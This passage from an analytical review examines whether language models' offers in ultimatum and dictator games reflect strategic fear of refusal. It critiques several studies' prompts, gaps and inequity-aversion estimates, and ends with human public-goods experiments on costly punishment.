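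Four of the five positive gaps are between 14 and 16 points, close to the 12-point gap between the human averages in the two large meta-analyses, but the models behaved quite differently. Opus 4.1 gave almost nothing as dictator and offered a fifth of the sum as proposer, much like a selfish player who expects responders to refuse very low offers but accept a modest one. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 24% and offered 38%, near the published human averages of 28% and 40%. This could reflect concern for the receiver combined with a sensible forecast of refusals, or the model could have learned the usual figures.

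The gaps also vary erratically with the stake. GPT-5.1's was 4 points at 20 rupees, 30 points at 2,000 and about 1 point at 200,000. Its ultimatum offers stayed between 42% and 50%, while its dictator gifts fell from 46% to 13% and then rose to 47%. The threat of refusal can't explain this swing, because a dictator faces no refusal at any stake. Polachek and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap turned negative at 200,000 rupees. They don't mention that Sonnet 4.5, which they count among the models with a reversed gap, offered 40% as proposer and gave 20% as dictator at 2,000 rupees. If they had tested only that sum, Sonnet 4.5 would have looked like one of the more strategic models.

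As dictator, Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half in all 300 replies at 20 rupees and all 300 at 200 rupees, and exactly a fifth in all 300 at 2,000 rupees. Repeating a question 300 times measures the model's answer to that question very precisely, but it doesn't show how the model would answer if the question were worded a little differently. Changing only the sum from 200 to 2,000 rupees lowered the share it gave by 30 percentage points.

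The paper has several slips. Its summary table sorts the models in a column headed "DG allocation > UG Offer?", but the five models marked "Yes" did the opposite. The text once calls Sonnet 4.5 "Sonnet 5.5". It also says that Opus 4.1 and Kimi K1.5 offered significantly more than people, though in the paper's own averages Opus is level with people and Kimi is far below them. More seriously, the list of identifiers used to access the models has GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 in place of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, so two of the five models with a positive gap may not be the ones the paper names.

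### Advice to offer as little as possible

Proposers in Andersen and colleagues' ultimatum game read a passage of game theory before they chose. According to the passage, a responder who wants as much money as possible should accept any offer above zero, so a proposer who expects this should offer the minimum. The researchers wrote it to elicit low offers at every stake, because half of their participants were responders, who could refuse low offers only if proposers made them. This helps explain why the villagers offered 19%, while proposers elsewhere average about 40%.

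The dictator prompt keeps the advice to give the minimum but leaves out the argument about the responder. GPT-4 gave between 48% and 50% as dictator at every stake despite this advice, which is stronger evidence of generosity than an even split in response to a neutral prompt. However, all the prompts begin by telling the model to respond as if it were human, so at least some of the sharing may be the model's imitation of a person taking part in an experiment.

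The advice probably lowered what other models gave. Henry's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave half of its 100 dollars in most rounds, while the version that Polachek and colleagues used averaged 14% as dictator. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the advice may not explain the whole difference. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* gives the payoffs and the number of rounds in its description of the rules. The Anthropic models it tested, including Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, offered 40% to 50% in the ultimatum game. Polachek's Sonnet averaged 37%, and the model that his team calls Opus 4.1 averaged 20%.

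The two prompts differ in more than the veto, which matters more for the argument than the low offers do. The ultimatum prompt also makes a longer case for a minimal offer, and it calls the other player a "responder" rather than a "receiver". Dictators read that the receiver's earnings depend on their decision, while proposers in the ultimatum game read that their own earnings depend on what both players decide. This wording emphasizes the dictator's responsibility for someone else and, for the proposer, the other player's strategy. It might therefore widen or narrow the gap between offers in the two games even if the model doesn't consider the risk of refusal.

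The advice is correct for a dictator who wants money, but in the ultimatum game it is correct only if responders are as compliant as the passage assumes. A selfish model that believed the passage would give nothing as dictator and offer one rupee as proposer, so its gap would be 5 points at 20 rupees and half a point at 200. DeepSeek-R1 came close at the smallest stake, with a gap of 6 points. A very small gap under these instructions therefore doesn't show that a model overlooked the veto, since it may have accepted the argument that nobody would use it.

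### Five reversed gaps

Polachek and colleagues put the reversed gaps down to a failure to distinguish games in which the responder can retaliate from games in which he can't. They are right that a strategic player would not behave this way, and the point extends well beyond selfish players. Suppose a player's satisfaction with giving a share *s* is *U*(*s*), and let *s*\* be the share she would choose as dictator. In the ultimatum game, she values a refusal at zero, so she tries to make

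*p*(*s*) × *U*(*s*)

as large as possible, where *p*(*s*) is the chance that the responder accepts. Now consider any offer below *s*\*. It satisfies her no better than *s*\* does, because *s*\* was her favorite division. It is also no more likely to succeed, because responders don't accept worse offers more readily. As long as she values *s*\* above zero, an offer below it can't be an improvement, and she never offers less as proposer than she gives as dictator.

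The result holds whether a player is selfish, dislikes inequality or feels bad about breaking a norm. The player only needs to have a stable view of how good each division is and to believe that higher offers are at least as likely to be accepted. Defaulting to an even split or copying the human averages wouldn't reverse the gap either. So a reversed gap of 26 or 31 points contradicts all four explanations of a model's offers in their simple form.

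Failure to tell the games apart is an unlikely explanation, because a model that couldn't distinguish them should give about the same in both. GPT-4 gave half when the offer couldn't be refused and less than a quarter when it could. These models responded strongly to the change of prompt, but they offered less under a threat of refusal, which should have raised their offers. They may have misunderstood what a refusal does, but their replies are bare numbers, which don't show how they interpreted the rules.

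Kimi K1.5's results are the best reason to doubt that misunderstanding is the full explanation. As proposer in the ultimatum game, it offered exactly one rupee in all 300 replies when it had 20 rupees to divide, and in all 300 when it had 200. This is the equilibrium offer for selfish players, and the passage in the prompt recommends it. Such consistency suggests that the model grasped the game's strategic side, at least as the instructions present it. It seems strange, then, that the same model gave 25% to 47% as dictator, where the same advice applied and the recipient could not refuse.

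One explanation is that the argument in the ultimatum prompt was more persuasive than the bare advice in the dictator prompt. The ultimatum prompt gave Kimi K1.5 reasons to think that one rupee was the right answer. The dictator prompt gave it only the obvious observation that giving less leaves more for oneself, which a decent person may disregard. Gemini 1.5 Pro's results also fit this explanation. It offered about one rupee out of 20 in both games, but with 200 rupees it offered about 1% as proposer and gave 14% as dictator.

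Polachek and colleagues also ran a version of the ultimatum prompt that differs from the first only in repeating, just before the request for a number, that the model should respond as if human. In their regression, this sentence raised Kimi K1.5's offers by about 30 points, which would take its average from 6% to roughly 37%, the same as its dictator average. GPT-4's offers rose by 15 points, enough to shrink its reversed gap from 26 points to about 11. If repeating six words can remove a 31-point gap, it is risky to treat that gap as a measure of the model's strategic understanding. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers didn't add the sentence to the dictator prompt, where it might have raised the gifts as well.

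A concern for people without power would also produce a reversed gap. The algebra above assumes that a player cares only about how the money is finally divided. But a player might feel responsible for a receiver who has no say, and feel free to bargain hard with a responder who can refuse. People have shown something similar: dictators gave more to recipients with no veto than proposers gave to responders whose veto was useless, though the two results come from different experiments. In a model, this would be a rather strong kind of intrinsic fairness, which is the opposite of what the authors infer, but their data can't rule it out. However, it doesn't easily explain Sonnet 4.5, whose gap changed sign with the stake, or Kimi K1.5, if a single sentence can account for most of its gap.

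The five models' results probably have more than one explanation. The argument for minimal offers explains the results for Kimi K1.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro well. GPT-4 and GPT-4o seem to split nearly evenly unless a prompt steers them away from it, as the ultimatum prompt partly did. Sonnet 4.5 seems too erratic to classify. A new run with the passage of advice removed from both prompts would test whether the wording caused the reversed gaps. If it did, the gaps should shrink or disappear. If the models favor recipients who cannot refuse, the gaps should remain.

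### DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was the only one of the ten models whose reasoning steps Polachek and colleagues could read. As dictator, it gave nothing in almost every reply. As proposer, its most common offer was one rupee, but it often offered more. The researchers report that it reasoned explicitly about how little it could offer without risking a refusal, and they print two examples, both with 20 rupees to divide and 493 rupees of prior wealth.

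In the first, the model begins with the textbook solution of offering one rupee. It writes that people sometimes refuse low offers as unfair, and that a refusal would cost it the 19 rupees it would otherwise keep. It considers 4, 5 and 6 rupees, noting that people often refuse offers under 20% and proposers tend to offer 30% to 40%. It settles on 5 as an offer that looks fair enough to be safe from refusal.

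The second example is much longer and less orderly. The model switches between 1, 5, 8 and 10 rupees at least a dozen times. It writes that the instructions push toward one rupee and that the experiment might be testing whether participants follow the advice. It also returns repeatedly to the request for a human answer, and ends with "Maybe 5."

The calculation in the first example makes sense. If the responder is certain to accept 5 rupees, offering 5 earns the proposer 15. Offering 1 earns 19 if the responder accepts, so it earns more on average only if the chance of acceptance is above 15/19, or about 79%. A proposer who believes the passage about compliant responders should offer 1, and one who believes the experimental literature should offer more. DeepSeek-R1 had both to consider and wavered between them. Its reasoning is better evidence that the chance of refusal affected an offer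 than any difference between averages can be, because the model wrote down the loss it was trying to avoid.

However, these examples aren't typical of the model's replies. Its average offer at that stake was 6.3% of the sum, or about 1.26 rupees. If every other reply offered one rupee, only about one reply in 15 could have offered 5. The paper prints no reasoning for the usual offer of one rupee, so it's unclear whether the model dismissed the risk of refusal in those cases or just followed the advice. Even in the printed examples, the model predicts what responders would do from remembered results about people, and its goal of answering as a human would competes with its goal of making money.

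### Stakes, wealth and one added sentence

Andersen's villagers offered 24% when the sum was 20 rupees and 12% when it was 20,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose share fell at every step, from 5.9% at the smallest stake to about 0.1% at the largest. In rupees, its average offers were a little over 1 out of 20, 2 or 3 out of 200, about 6 out of 2,000 and about 20 out of 20,000. Polachek and colleagues suggest that the model can take the value of the stakes into account. This is doubtful, because a proposer who always offers some token amount will offer a smaller share of a larger sum even if it ignores the stakes. Kimi K1.5 is the clearest example, since it offered 1 rupee out of both 20 and 200, which is 5% of the first sum and 0.5% of the second.

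In the regression, a thousandfold increase in the sum goes with a fall of about 14 points in the share that people offer. Opus 4.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to this, with falls of 6 or 7 points, while the other models' offers fell less or did not fall. These estimates pool both versions of the ultimatum prompt, but Opus 4.1 responded differently to each. With the first version, its sensitivity to the stakes was almost exactly the same as people's. With the second, which added a sentence repeating the request to respond as if human, that sensitivity nearly vanished, and the fitted offers stayed close to 40% whatever the sum.

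The average offer in the 2004 meta-analysis of ultimatum games was 40%, about twice what people offered after reading the instructions in this experiment. When the researchers asked Opus 4.1 a second time to act like a human, its offers moved away from the participants' and toward that published average. This shift is consistent with copying published results, but not with predicting how Indian villagers respond when a month's wages are at stake. With the first prompt, the model's average offer across all stakes was 20%, close to the villagers' 19%, but their offers differed widely at particular stakes. The model offered 37% at 200 rupees, more than double the villagers' share, and 8% at 2,000 rupees, about half of theirs.

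The same sentence affected the other models differently. DeepSeek-R1's offers rose by about 8 points, GPT-4o's by 5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 3. Offers from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell slightly. Sonnet 4.5 offered exactly 30% in all 1,500 replies, whatever the stake or its prior wealth, which was 7 points less than before. Polachek and colleagues conclude that the models were responding to wording and had no real grasp of how people behave, which seems right for Sonnet at least.

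Prior wealth did not significantly change the villagers' offers. It lowered the offers of nine models, by 15 points for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5, 9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and between 1 and 4 for the other five. Gemini 1.5 Pro offered 1 point more. A model that disliked inequality and counted its 493 rupees as part of its advantage over the responder should have offered more when it had that money. A selfish model might offer less, because a proposer who already has money can more easily risk a refusal.

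That would be a strategic response to wealth, and the dictator game can test for it. A dictator runs no risk, so wealth shouldn't affect a selfish dictator's gift. The published averages for that game combine the two wealth levels. At stakes of 20,000 rupees, though, Sonnet 4.5's average gift was 35%, with exactly the spread that would result if half of the replies gave 50% and the other half gave 20%. Because the model was so consistent at the other stakes, it most likely gave one answer with prior wealth and the other without. If so, wealth changed its gift even though the recipient couldn't refuse, so willingness to take risks can't be the reason.

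### Other comparisons and weaker threats

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* could support a larger comparison. It covers 25 models and 38 games, including both the ultimatum game and the dictator game. It reports ultimatum offers for Anthropic's models and notes that OpenAI's newest models offer less, but it gives no dictator gifts, so the gap between the two can't be calculated from the paper alone. The data are public, but the gap might still be hard to interpret, because most of the games last ten rounds with the same partner and the fairness games aren't among the listed exceptions. A responder who refuses in an early round can lead the proposer to offer more later. The gap would then include the value of staying on good terms with someone who can keep refusing, as well as the fear of a single refusal.

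Zhang and colleagues also ran both games, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. As dictator, the model gave 46% under a neutral prompt. A generous persona raised this only to 49%, while a selfish one cut it to 22%, although the two persona prompts differed by a single word. The researchers were studying the model's internal workings and used the ultimatum game to test whether an intervention developed in the dictator game would carry over. It moved ultimatum offers in the same direction as dictator gifts. This suggests that a common internal source influences sharing with and without the threat of refusal, but it doesn't show how much the threat adds. Their matched prompts would be a good template for a test comparing the two games, with one sentence changed instead of the persona.

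Polachek and colleagues collected their last replies in January 2026, and neither of the other two-game studies covers a model released since the middle of that year. The five-to-five split therefore applies to an older generation of models. There is no simple trend within that generation either, since the gap was positive for GPT-3.5 Turbo, reversed for the later GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and positive again for GPT-5.1.

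None of these three studies weakens the threat of refusal by degrees, and in the stories by Chan and colleagues the proposer never loses anything when an offer is refused. The closest to a graded test is *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), which had models negotiate a price as buyers and sellers in six situations that differed in how much power each side had. A negotiator's power depended on how good its alternative was if the talks failed and how much time it had. The models' opening offers hardly reflected these differences. Sellers from the GPT-4.1 series opened at 235,000 dollars, the top of the range in which a deal was possible, even when they were weak. The paper also cites low opening bids from strong buyers as evidence that the models ignored leverage, but a strong buyer has good reason to start low.

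The concessions after the opening are more telling. The models conceded more when they were strong and less when they were weak, while a negotiator who feared that the other side would walk away would do the opposite. Only GPT-4.1-nano held its position more firmly when it had the power to do so. These results count against strategic fairness in the models that the paper tested. They don't carry over directly to the ultimatum game, where an extreme opening is riskier. A negotiator who opens too high can come down in the next round, but a proposer who offers too little loses everything at once.

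## Whether models refuse unfair offers and expect others to

An offer is evidence of strategic fairness only if it follows the proposer's forecast of which offers the responder will refuse. For example, an offer of 50 dollars out of 100 can be entirely selfish if she thinks he would refuse anything less, but it can't be strategic if she thinks he would accept 10. Researchers can look for a model's forecast by making it the responder or by asking it what other responders would do.

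A responder who refuses 10 dollars in a single round with a stranger loses 10 dollars and gains nothing later. A desire to earn more can't explain that choice, so a refusal points to a preference, a norm or a habit copied from people who refuse.

### How much generosity the risk of refusal can justify

Suppose responders always accept an even split of 100 tokens. A smaller offer of *x* earns the proposer more on average if

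*p*(*x*) > 50 / (100 − *x*),

where *p*(*x*) is the chance that the responder accepts. The chance has to be above 56% for an offer of 10, 62.5% for an offer of 20 and 83% for an offer of 40. Now take a model that offers 50 but predicts that 80% of responders would accept 20. Offering 20 would earn it 64 tokens on average, so by its own forecast it gives up 14 tokens, and fear of refusal can't be the reason.

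Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025), in *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, report both proposers' offers and responders' decisions for people and for 17 open models. Proposers had 40 euros and could offer either half or a fifth, and responders decided whether to accept a fifth. In the human data, which come from an earlier experiment with 4,166 participants, 81% of responders accepted. The unequal offer was worth about 26 euros on average to the proposer and the equal one at most 20, yet 81% of human proposers chose the equal one. They either cared about something besides money or badly overestimated the risk of rejection.

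The models accepted the unequal split 80% of the time, almost exactly as often as people. That average is misleading, because five models accepted every time and another accepted only 20% of the time. Most of the prompts also gave the model a character. From the fairest character to the most ruthless, equal offers fell from 91% to 17%, while acceptance of the unequal split rose from 69% to 75%. Offering the unequal split earns a proposer more if it is accepted more than 62.5% of the time, so a proposer who expected others to answer the same way would have earned more by offering it in either case. The models' offers changed with the character much more than any change in the risk of refusal could justify. How the characters compare with real people is unclear, because Ferraz and colleagues contradict themselves on whether selfish people accept the unequal split more often.

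In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024) trained a proposer to split 10 dollars with each of three responders. The proposer was a simple learning program, not a language model, and its only reward was the money it kept, so only refusals could lead it to offer more. The first responder also learned to maximize its money and came to accept any split, so the proposer learned to make unfair offers. The second imitated GPT-4's answers when GPT-4 played an ordinary person called Jerry. It refused offers under 2 dollars, and the proposer settled on giving 2 dollars. The third imitated GPT-4 playing a Jerry who cared a lot about fairness. It refused lower offers, so the proposer settled near an even split despite having no concern for the responder.

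### Early forecasts of human refusals

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* measured fairly directly how models forecast people's responses to offers. Each prompt described an offer to a named person, such as Ms. Huang, and ended partway through a sentence about what she decided to do. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai compared the probabilities that the model gave to "accept" and "reject". The largest of five OpenAI models followed the human pattern, in which offers of half or more are almost certain to be accepted and offers of a tenth or less are rarely accepted. The smaller models gave about the same chance of acceptance whatever the offer. A selfish proposer who believed the smaller models' forecasts would offer nothing, since offering more would not make acceptance more likely.

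The largest model also predicted that men would accept 2 dollars out of 10 from a woman 60% of the time, while women would accept the same offer from a man only 20% of the time. Offering 2 dollars is as profitable as an even split if it is accepted 62.5% of the time. A strategic proposer who used these forecasts would therefore prefer the even split in both cases, but would lose little on average by offering 2 dollars in the first case.

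These models are now only of historical interest. The researchers also simulated responders but not proposers, so their results can't show whether the same model would have used its forecast when making an offer.

### Six models as proposer and responder

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models what they would offer and what they would accept. The sums were $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI. The researchers repeated each combination at least 50 times in fresh prompts and discarded replies that were incomplete or didn't add up. The prompts contained no characters or advice about game theory, unlike those that Polachek and colleagues adapted from the Indian villages.

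The table gives averages over all sums and pairings. The last column converts the smallest acceptable offer into *a*, the weight that Fehr and Schmidt's formula puts on having less than the other player. If the smallest acceptable share is *t*, then *a* = *t* / (1 − 2*t*).

| Model | Average offer | Smallest acceptable offer | Implied *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% | 0.15 |
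| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 33% | 16% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% | 1.3 |

Mistral's value of 7.1 looks extreme mainly because the formula rises very steeply as the smallest acceptable offer approaches an even split. A minimum of 45% would give a value of 4.5, and a minimum of 48% would give 12.

Araujo and Uhlig sort the answers into three patterns. In "Spock mode", the model keeps nearly everything as proposer and accepts nearly anything as responder. In "human mode", it offers a fair share and refuses low offers. In "altruistic mode", it gives away considerably more than half. The same model can show more than one pattern. With 10 dollars at stake, Llama 3.3 gave about 92% when it played for itself against another AI, but recommended giving about 20% when it advised a person.

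Four of the models offered a smaller share when the sum was larger. For each tenfold increase in the sum, the share fell by about 5 percentage points for DeepSeek and Mistral, 9 for Llama 3.3 and 13 for Llama 3.2. GPT-5 mini's share hardly changed, and Gemma's rose by 6 points. Gemma's rise came mostly from its advice to people facing an AI, where the fitted share rose from about zero at $10 to 86% at $10,000. Expected refusals can't plausibly explain that increase, and Gemma's own smallest acceptable offer fell as the sum grew.

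On average, every model offered more than the minimum it said it would accept, but not in every pairing. DeepSeek advised people facing another AI to offer 10%, whatever the sum. When DeepSeek was the AI responder in the same situation, its minimum ranged from about 27% of the smallest sum to 13% of the largest, so it would have refused the offers it recommended.

### Money left on the table

Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much a proposer gives up compared with making the best possible offer. For human responders, they assumed that everyone accepts 25% or more and refuses anything less, so a proposer does best by keeping 75%. For AI responders, they used the average of the smallest offers the model itself would accept in each situation. The table shows the share of the best possible payoff that each model gave up when it played for itself.

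| Model | Against another AI | Against a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 11% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 28% | not reported |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 97% |

The researchers conclude that the models do not try to maximize expected earnings. The figures support this for Llama 3.3, which gave nearly everything away, but they combine losses from offering far too much with losses from offering slightly too little and being refused. GPT-5 mini's average offer to a person was below 20%, which the 25% rule treats as refused, so it earns zero. But in the human data that Ferraz and colleagues used, 81% of responders accepted a fifth, so offering a fifth would earn the proposer about 65% of the sum on average, more than an even split would.

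The sharp cutoff also counts sensible caution as waste. A proposer who offers a person 40% keeps 60%, which is a fifth less than the assumed maximum of 75%, and an even split gives up a third. Yet 40% is about what people offer on average, and it can be the most profitable offer when the chance of acceptance rises gradually with the amount. A fairer benchmark would use the acceptance rate at each possible offer, ideally the rate the model itself predicts. Araujo and Uhlig didn't ask the models for these predictions.

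### Generosity as insurance

The models had to write a reason before they gave their numbers. In Spock mode, they mostly used backward induction, often adding that real responders may care about fairness. In human mode, they appealed to equity and the chance of acceptance. To justify giving away more than half, they described refusal as the main danger and a generous offer as the safest way to get something, and they seldom mentioned kindness. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI so that the AI would be likely to accept.

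The first version of Araujo and Uhlig's paper suggested that training on human ratings had made some models too polite. In a revised abstract, they say that the apparently altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk" and call the models' reasoning puzzling. If so, the models share strategically, because the other side could otherwise make them worse off.

Offering 9 of 10 dollars is still a poor way to maximize earnings, because the proposer keeps only 1 dollar even if the responder is certain to accept. An even split earns more on average unless the responder would refuse it more than 80% of the time. Llama 3.2's average offer of 68% would beat an even split only if more than a third of responders refused half the money. Hardly anyone expects people to refuse that often, and Llama 3.2's own average demand was 36%. These models seem to have maximized the chance of a deal with little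 regard for how much they would earn from it.

The researchers caution that a model's stated rationale doesn't guarantee that any coherent optimization produced its offer. Many replies misused game theory, for instance by appealing to tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, in a game with one round. The researchers also count it as a mistake when a model calls a very generous split a Nash equilibrium. Such a split can be one, but backward induction rules it out.

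Araujo and Uhlig didn't run a dictator game, which would help show whether Llama 3.3 and Mistral give away most of the money to guard against refusal. If they do, their gifts should shrink sharply when the other player can't refuse. If they still give away more than half, the stated concern about risk was only a justification.

### Offering half and accepting almost anything

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, tested Google's Gemma-7B in an ultimatum game with sums from 2 to 10 units, repeating each case 100 times. As responder, the model accepted almost any positive offer. As proposer, in versions that gave the players male or female names, it offered between 46% and 48% of the sum. The researchers estimated its aversion to getting less than the other player at 0.454 and its aversion to getting more at 0.542, whereas people are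 usually more averse to getting less. Their second model, Qwen, played only a gambling game, so they did not estimate its inequity aversion.

Neither of Gemma's weights is reliable. A responder with *a* = 0.454 refuses anything under 24% of the sum, but one who accepts 1 unit out of 10 can't have an *a* above 0.125. The very small sums may explain the discrepancy, because 1 unit out of 4 is a quarter of the total and accepting it reveals little about a model's tolerance for unfairness. The weight on being ahead comes from offers that the responder could refuse, so it also reflects any generosity meant to avoid refusal.

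Making equal offers while accepting low ones is more informative than the estimates. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, a player who shares equally out of a dislike of being ahead has *b* above one half. Since they assume that *a* is at least as large as *b*, this player must also refuse anything below 25%. A model that offers half and accepts a tenth therefore can't have the kind of inequity aversion they describe.

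A model that offers half but would accept much less could care about the other player's payoff when it is ahead and not mind being behind. It could also expect other responders to be much more demanding than it is, which would make its equal offers strategic. Or it could split evenly by default as proposer and, when asked what it would accept, recall the textbook answer that something is better than nothing. To test the strategic explanation, a researcher could ask the model how often other people would accept each offer. If it predicts that nearly everyone would accept a tenth of the total and still offers half, its offer isn't strategic.

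People also rarely show a large mismatch between the roles. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) cites experiments in which people who offered more also demanded more, and in which responders tended to refuse offers lower than the ones they would have made. The paper explains this partly by universalization, which means judging a strategy by what would happen if everyone followed it. In its model, someone who gives this reasoning enough weight never makes an offer that they would refuse. The required weight, on a scale from 0 to 1, depends on how much they mind being behind (*a*). It is 0.46 when *a* is 0.5 and 0.03 when *a* is 3. DeepSeek's advice to offer a tenth does not meet the standard of making only offers one would accept.

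### Human and AI partners

Four of the six models Araujo and Uhlig tested offered a larger share to a person than to another AI. The difference was 27 points for DeepSeek, 13 for Llama 3.2, and 7 each for GPT-5 mini and Mistral. Llama 3.3 showed little difference, and Gemma offered people 24 points less.

When DeepSeek played for itself, it offered a person about half at every sum, but its fitted offers to another AI fell from 54% of $10 to 6% of $10,000. A model that offered half of the two smaller sums and a tenth of the two larger ones would produce the same fitted line.

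A selfish model could have a strategic reason to offer people more than it offers another AI, since people are known to refuse unfair offers and an AI might accept any offer. The thresholds support this explanation only for Llama 3.2, which also told human responders to demand more than it demanded as an AI. DeepSeek, GPT-5 mini and Mistral offered people more but told them to demand less than the models demanded as AIs. Their offers and advice aren't necessarily inconsistent, since a model can believe that people *should* accept low offers and also expect that they often won't.

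The other explanation is that the model gives more weight to a person's earnings than to an AI's, perhaps because the AI has no obvious use for money. The ultimatum game can't distinguish this from a prediction that people are more likely to refuse, but the dictator game can, because the partner has no power to refuse. If the model still gives people more in that game, the difference reflects the weight it gives their earnings or a norm it follows.

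*Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026) repeated the experiment on five consumer chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and two versions of Gemini. All five offered 30% to 47% on average, without the extremes of the earlier study. They offered people 4 to 25 points more than they offered an AI, and demanded 11 to 26 points more when they acted for a person. Gu attributes these results to training that makes models behave as if they were human. The models may instead offer people more because they have learned that people refuse low offers, which is a simpler explanation and fits the offers equally well. The higher demands on behalf of a person are harder to explain this way, because a responder in a single round doesn't need to predict whether anyone will refuse.

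People don't seem to make the same distinction in this game. Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024), in *Ultimatum bargaining*, found that participants generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, though they were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person. People do distinguish between the two in a guessing game where the equilibrium is for everyone to choose zero. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, found that participants chose lower numbers against language models than against people. Those who chose zero cited the models' reasoning ability and, unexpectedly, their willingness to cooperate.

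According to *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, a machine's refusal has no social meaning because the machine isn't enforcing a norm. That may affect whether a proposer feels rebuked, but a selfish proposer loses the same amount of money whether a person or a machine refuses.

### Demands that cost nothing

In experiments on people, a participant's smallest acceptable offer can be binding, so someone who sets it too high can lose real money. The models in these studies face no such loss. When a model answers that it would refuse any offer under 40%, it could be describing what a principled person would say.

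This objection is strongest against the estimates of inequity aversion, which treat the stated threshold as the amount the model is willing to give up to avoid an unfair split. The wording is also a problem, because Araujo and Uhlig asked the model what it "would" accept when it was the responder, but what the person "should" accept when it was an adviser. Some of the difference between AI and human responders may therefore come from comparing a prediction with a recommendation.

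Ferraz and colleagues avoided the hypothetical wording by asking for a decision on a specific offer, but the model still has no money to lose. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used prompts to induce a particular mood in the models, then asked the same kind of question about every unequal split of several sums. Most of the models refused more often when the mood was sadness or disgust, as people have done in earlier experiments. The paper suggests that the models may have learned these well-known effects from their training data. Such refusals are poor evidence of what the model itself would sacrifice.

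In repeated games, refusing an offer can influence later ones. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) simulated 300 pairs of people playing ten rounds, with a language model making their choices. Average offers fell from 40 in the first round to 27 in the last. Refusals rose to 19% in the seventh round and then dropped to about 2%. Responders' earlier refusals hadn't secured fair treatment for long, and by the end they were accepting offers well below the opening ones, which gave proposers who noticed good reason to keep their offers low.

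The objection matters less when researchers want only the model's forecast of what others will refuse. That forecast can guide the model's offers even if the model has nothing at stake, and researchers can check it against how responders actually behave. They can also set the forecast by stating acceptance rates in the prompt, which works even if the model would never refuse an offer itself.

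## Contributions to a public good with and without punishment

Some public goods games let players pay to reduce one another's earnings, which economists call costly punishment. Players can use it against free-riders, much as a responder in an ultimatum game gives up money to make the proposer poorer by refusing a low offer. Researchers can also test for strategic fairness this way, by keeping the contribution decision the same and adding or removing the threat of punishment.

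### How much punishment deters free-riding

The standard version uses the same numbers as the earlier example of four people with 20 dollars each. In tokens, a player's earnings are

20 − (own contribution) + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions).

A player loses 0.6 tokens on each token she contributes, so contributing all 20 leaves her 12 tokens poorer than contributing nothing. In many versions, a punishment point costs the player who assigns it 1 token and removes 3 from the target, so four points cancel the gain from free-riding. If the other three players contribute everything, a free-rider earns 44 tokens before punishment and 32 after it, the same as she would have earned by contributing all 20.

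Deterrence depends on how much more punishment a free-rider gets than a contributor. If *P*(*g*) is the number of points a player expects after contributing *g* tokens, a selfish player prefers contributing everything to contributing nothing when

3 × [*P*(0) − *P*(20)] > 12.

A group that gives four punishment points to free-riders and four to full contributors does not deter free-riding. For smaller cuts in contributions, each token withheld gains the player 0.6, so withholding it must draw at least 0.2 extra punishment points to stop being profitable.

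Punishers also have to pay for the punishment. If the three other players split the cost of four points, each pays 1.33 tokens, and each gains 8 if the free-rider then contributes 20 in the next round. In a group that stays together, even a selfish player can therefore find punishment worthwhile, though she would rather leave the cost to others. In the last round she can't gain from later contributions, so she doesn't punish. If all the players know that they are all selfish, backward induction removes the threat from every earlier round too, and nobody contributes.

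### People with and without the threat

Fehr and Gächter tested this prediction on 112 students, using the payoffs above, in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999 working paper; final version 2000). Each student played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In three sessions, the groups changed at random every round, and in the other two the same four people stayed together. The rounds with punishment came first in three of the five sessions. Students learned about the second set of rounds only after finishing the first.

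The punishment rule differed slightly from the one above. Each point cut the target's earnings for the round by 10%, and cost the punisher from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten. Three points were enough to make free-riding unprofitable in a group of full contributors, since they cut the free-rider's earnings from 44 tokens to about 31.

| Groups | Punishment | Average contribution, all rounds | Average contribution, final round | Students contributing nothing in final round |
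|---|---|---|---|---|
| New every round | No | 3.7 | 1.9 | 75% |
| New every round | Yes | 11.5 | 12.3 | 8% |
| Fixed | No | 7.5 | 3.2 | 53% |
| Fixed | Yes | 17.0 | 18.2 | 0% |

When Fehr and Gächter removed punishment after ten rounds, contributions dropped immediately. In the changing groups, they had held steady at around 12 tokens with punishment and eventually settled just below 2 without it. The four fixed groups that began with punishment averaged 18.1 tokens in the last round with it and 3.6 in the last round without it. In the sessions with the opposite order, contributions jumped in the first round with punishment, before anyone had used it, evidently because the students anticipated what the others would do.

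Fehr and Gächter defined free-riders as students who contributed nothing in more than half of the rounds without punishment. They made up 53% of students in changing groups and 20% in fixed ones. With punishment, the same students contributed 10 to 12 tokens more on average. I think this is better evidence of strategic fairness than the group averages, because these students had given little when nobody could punish them.

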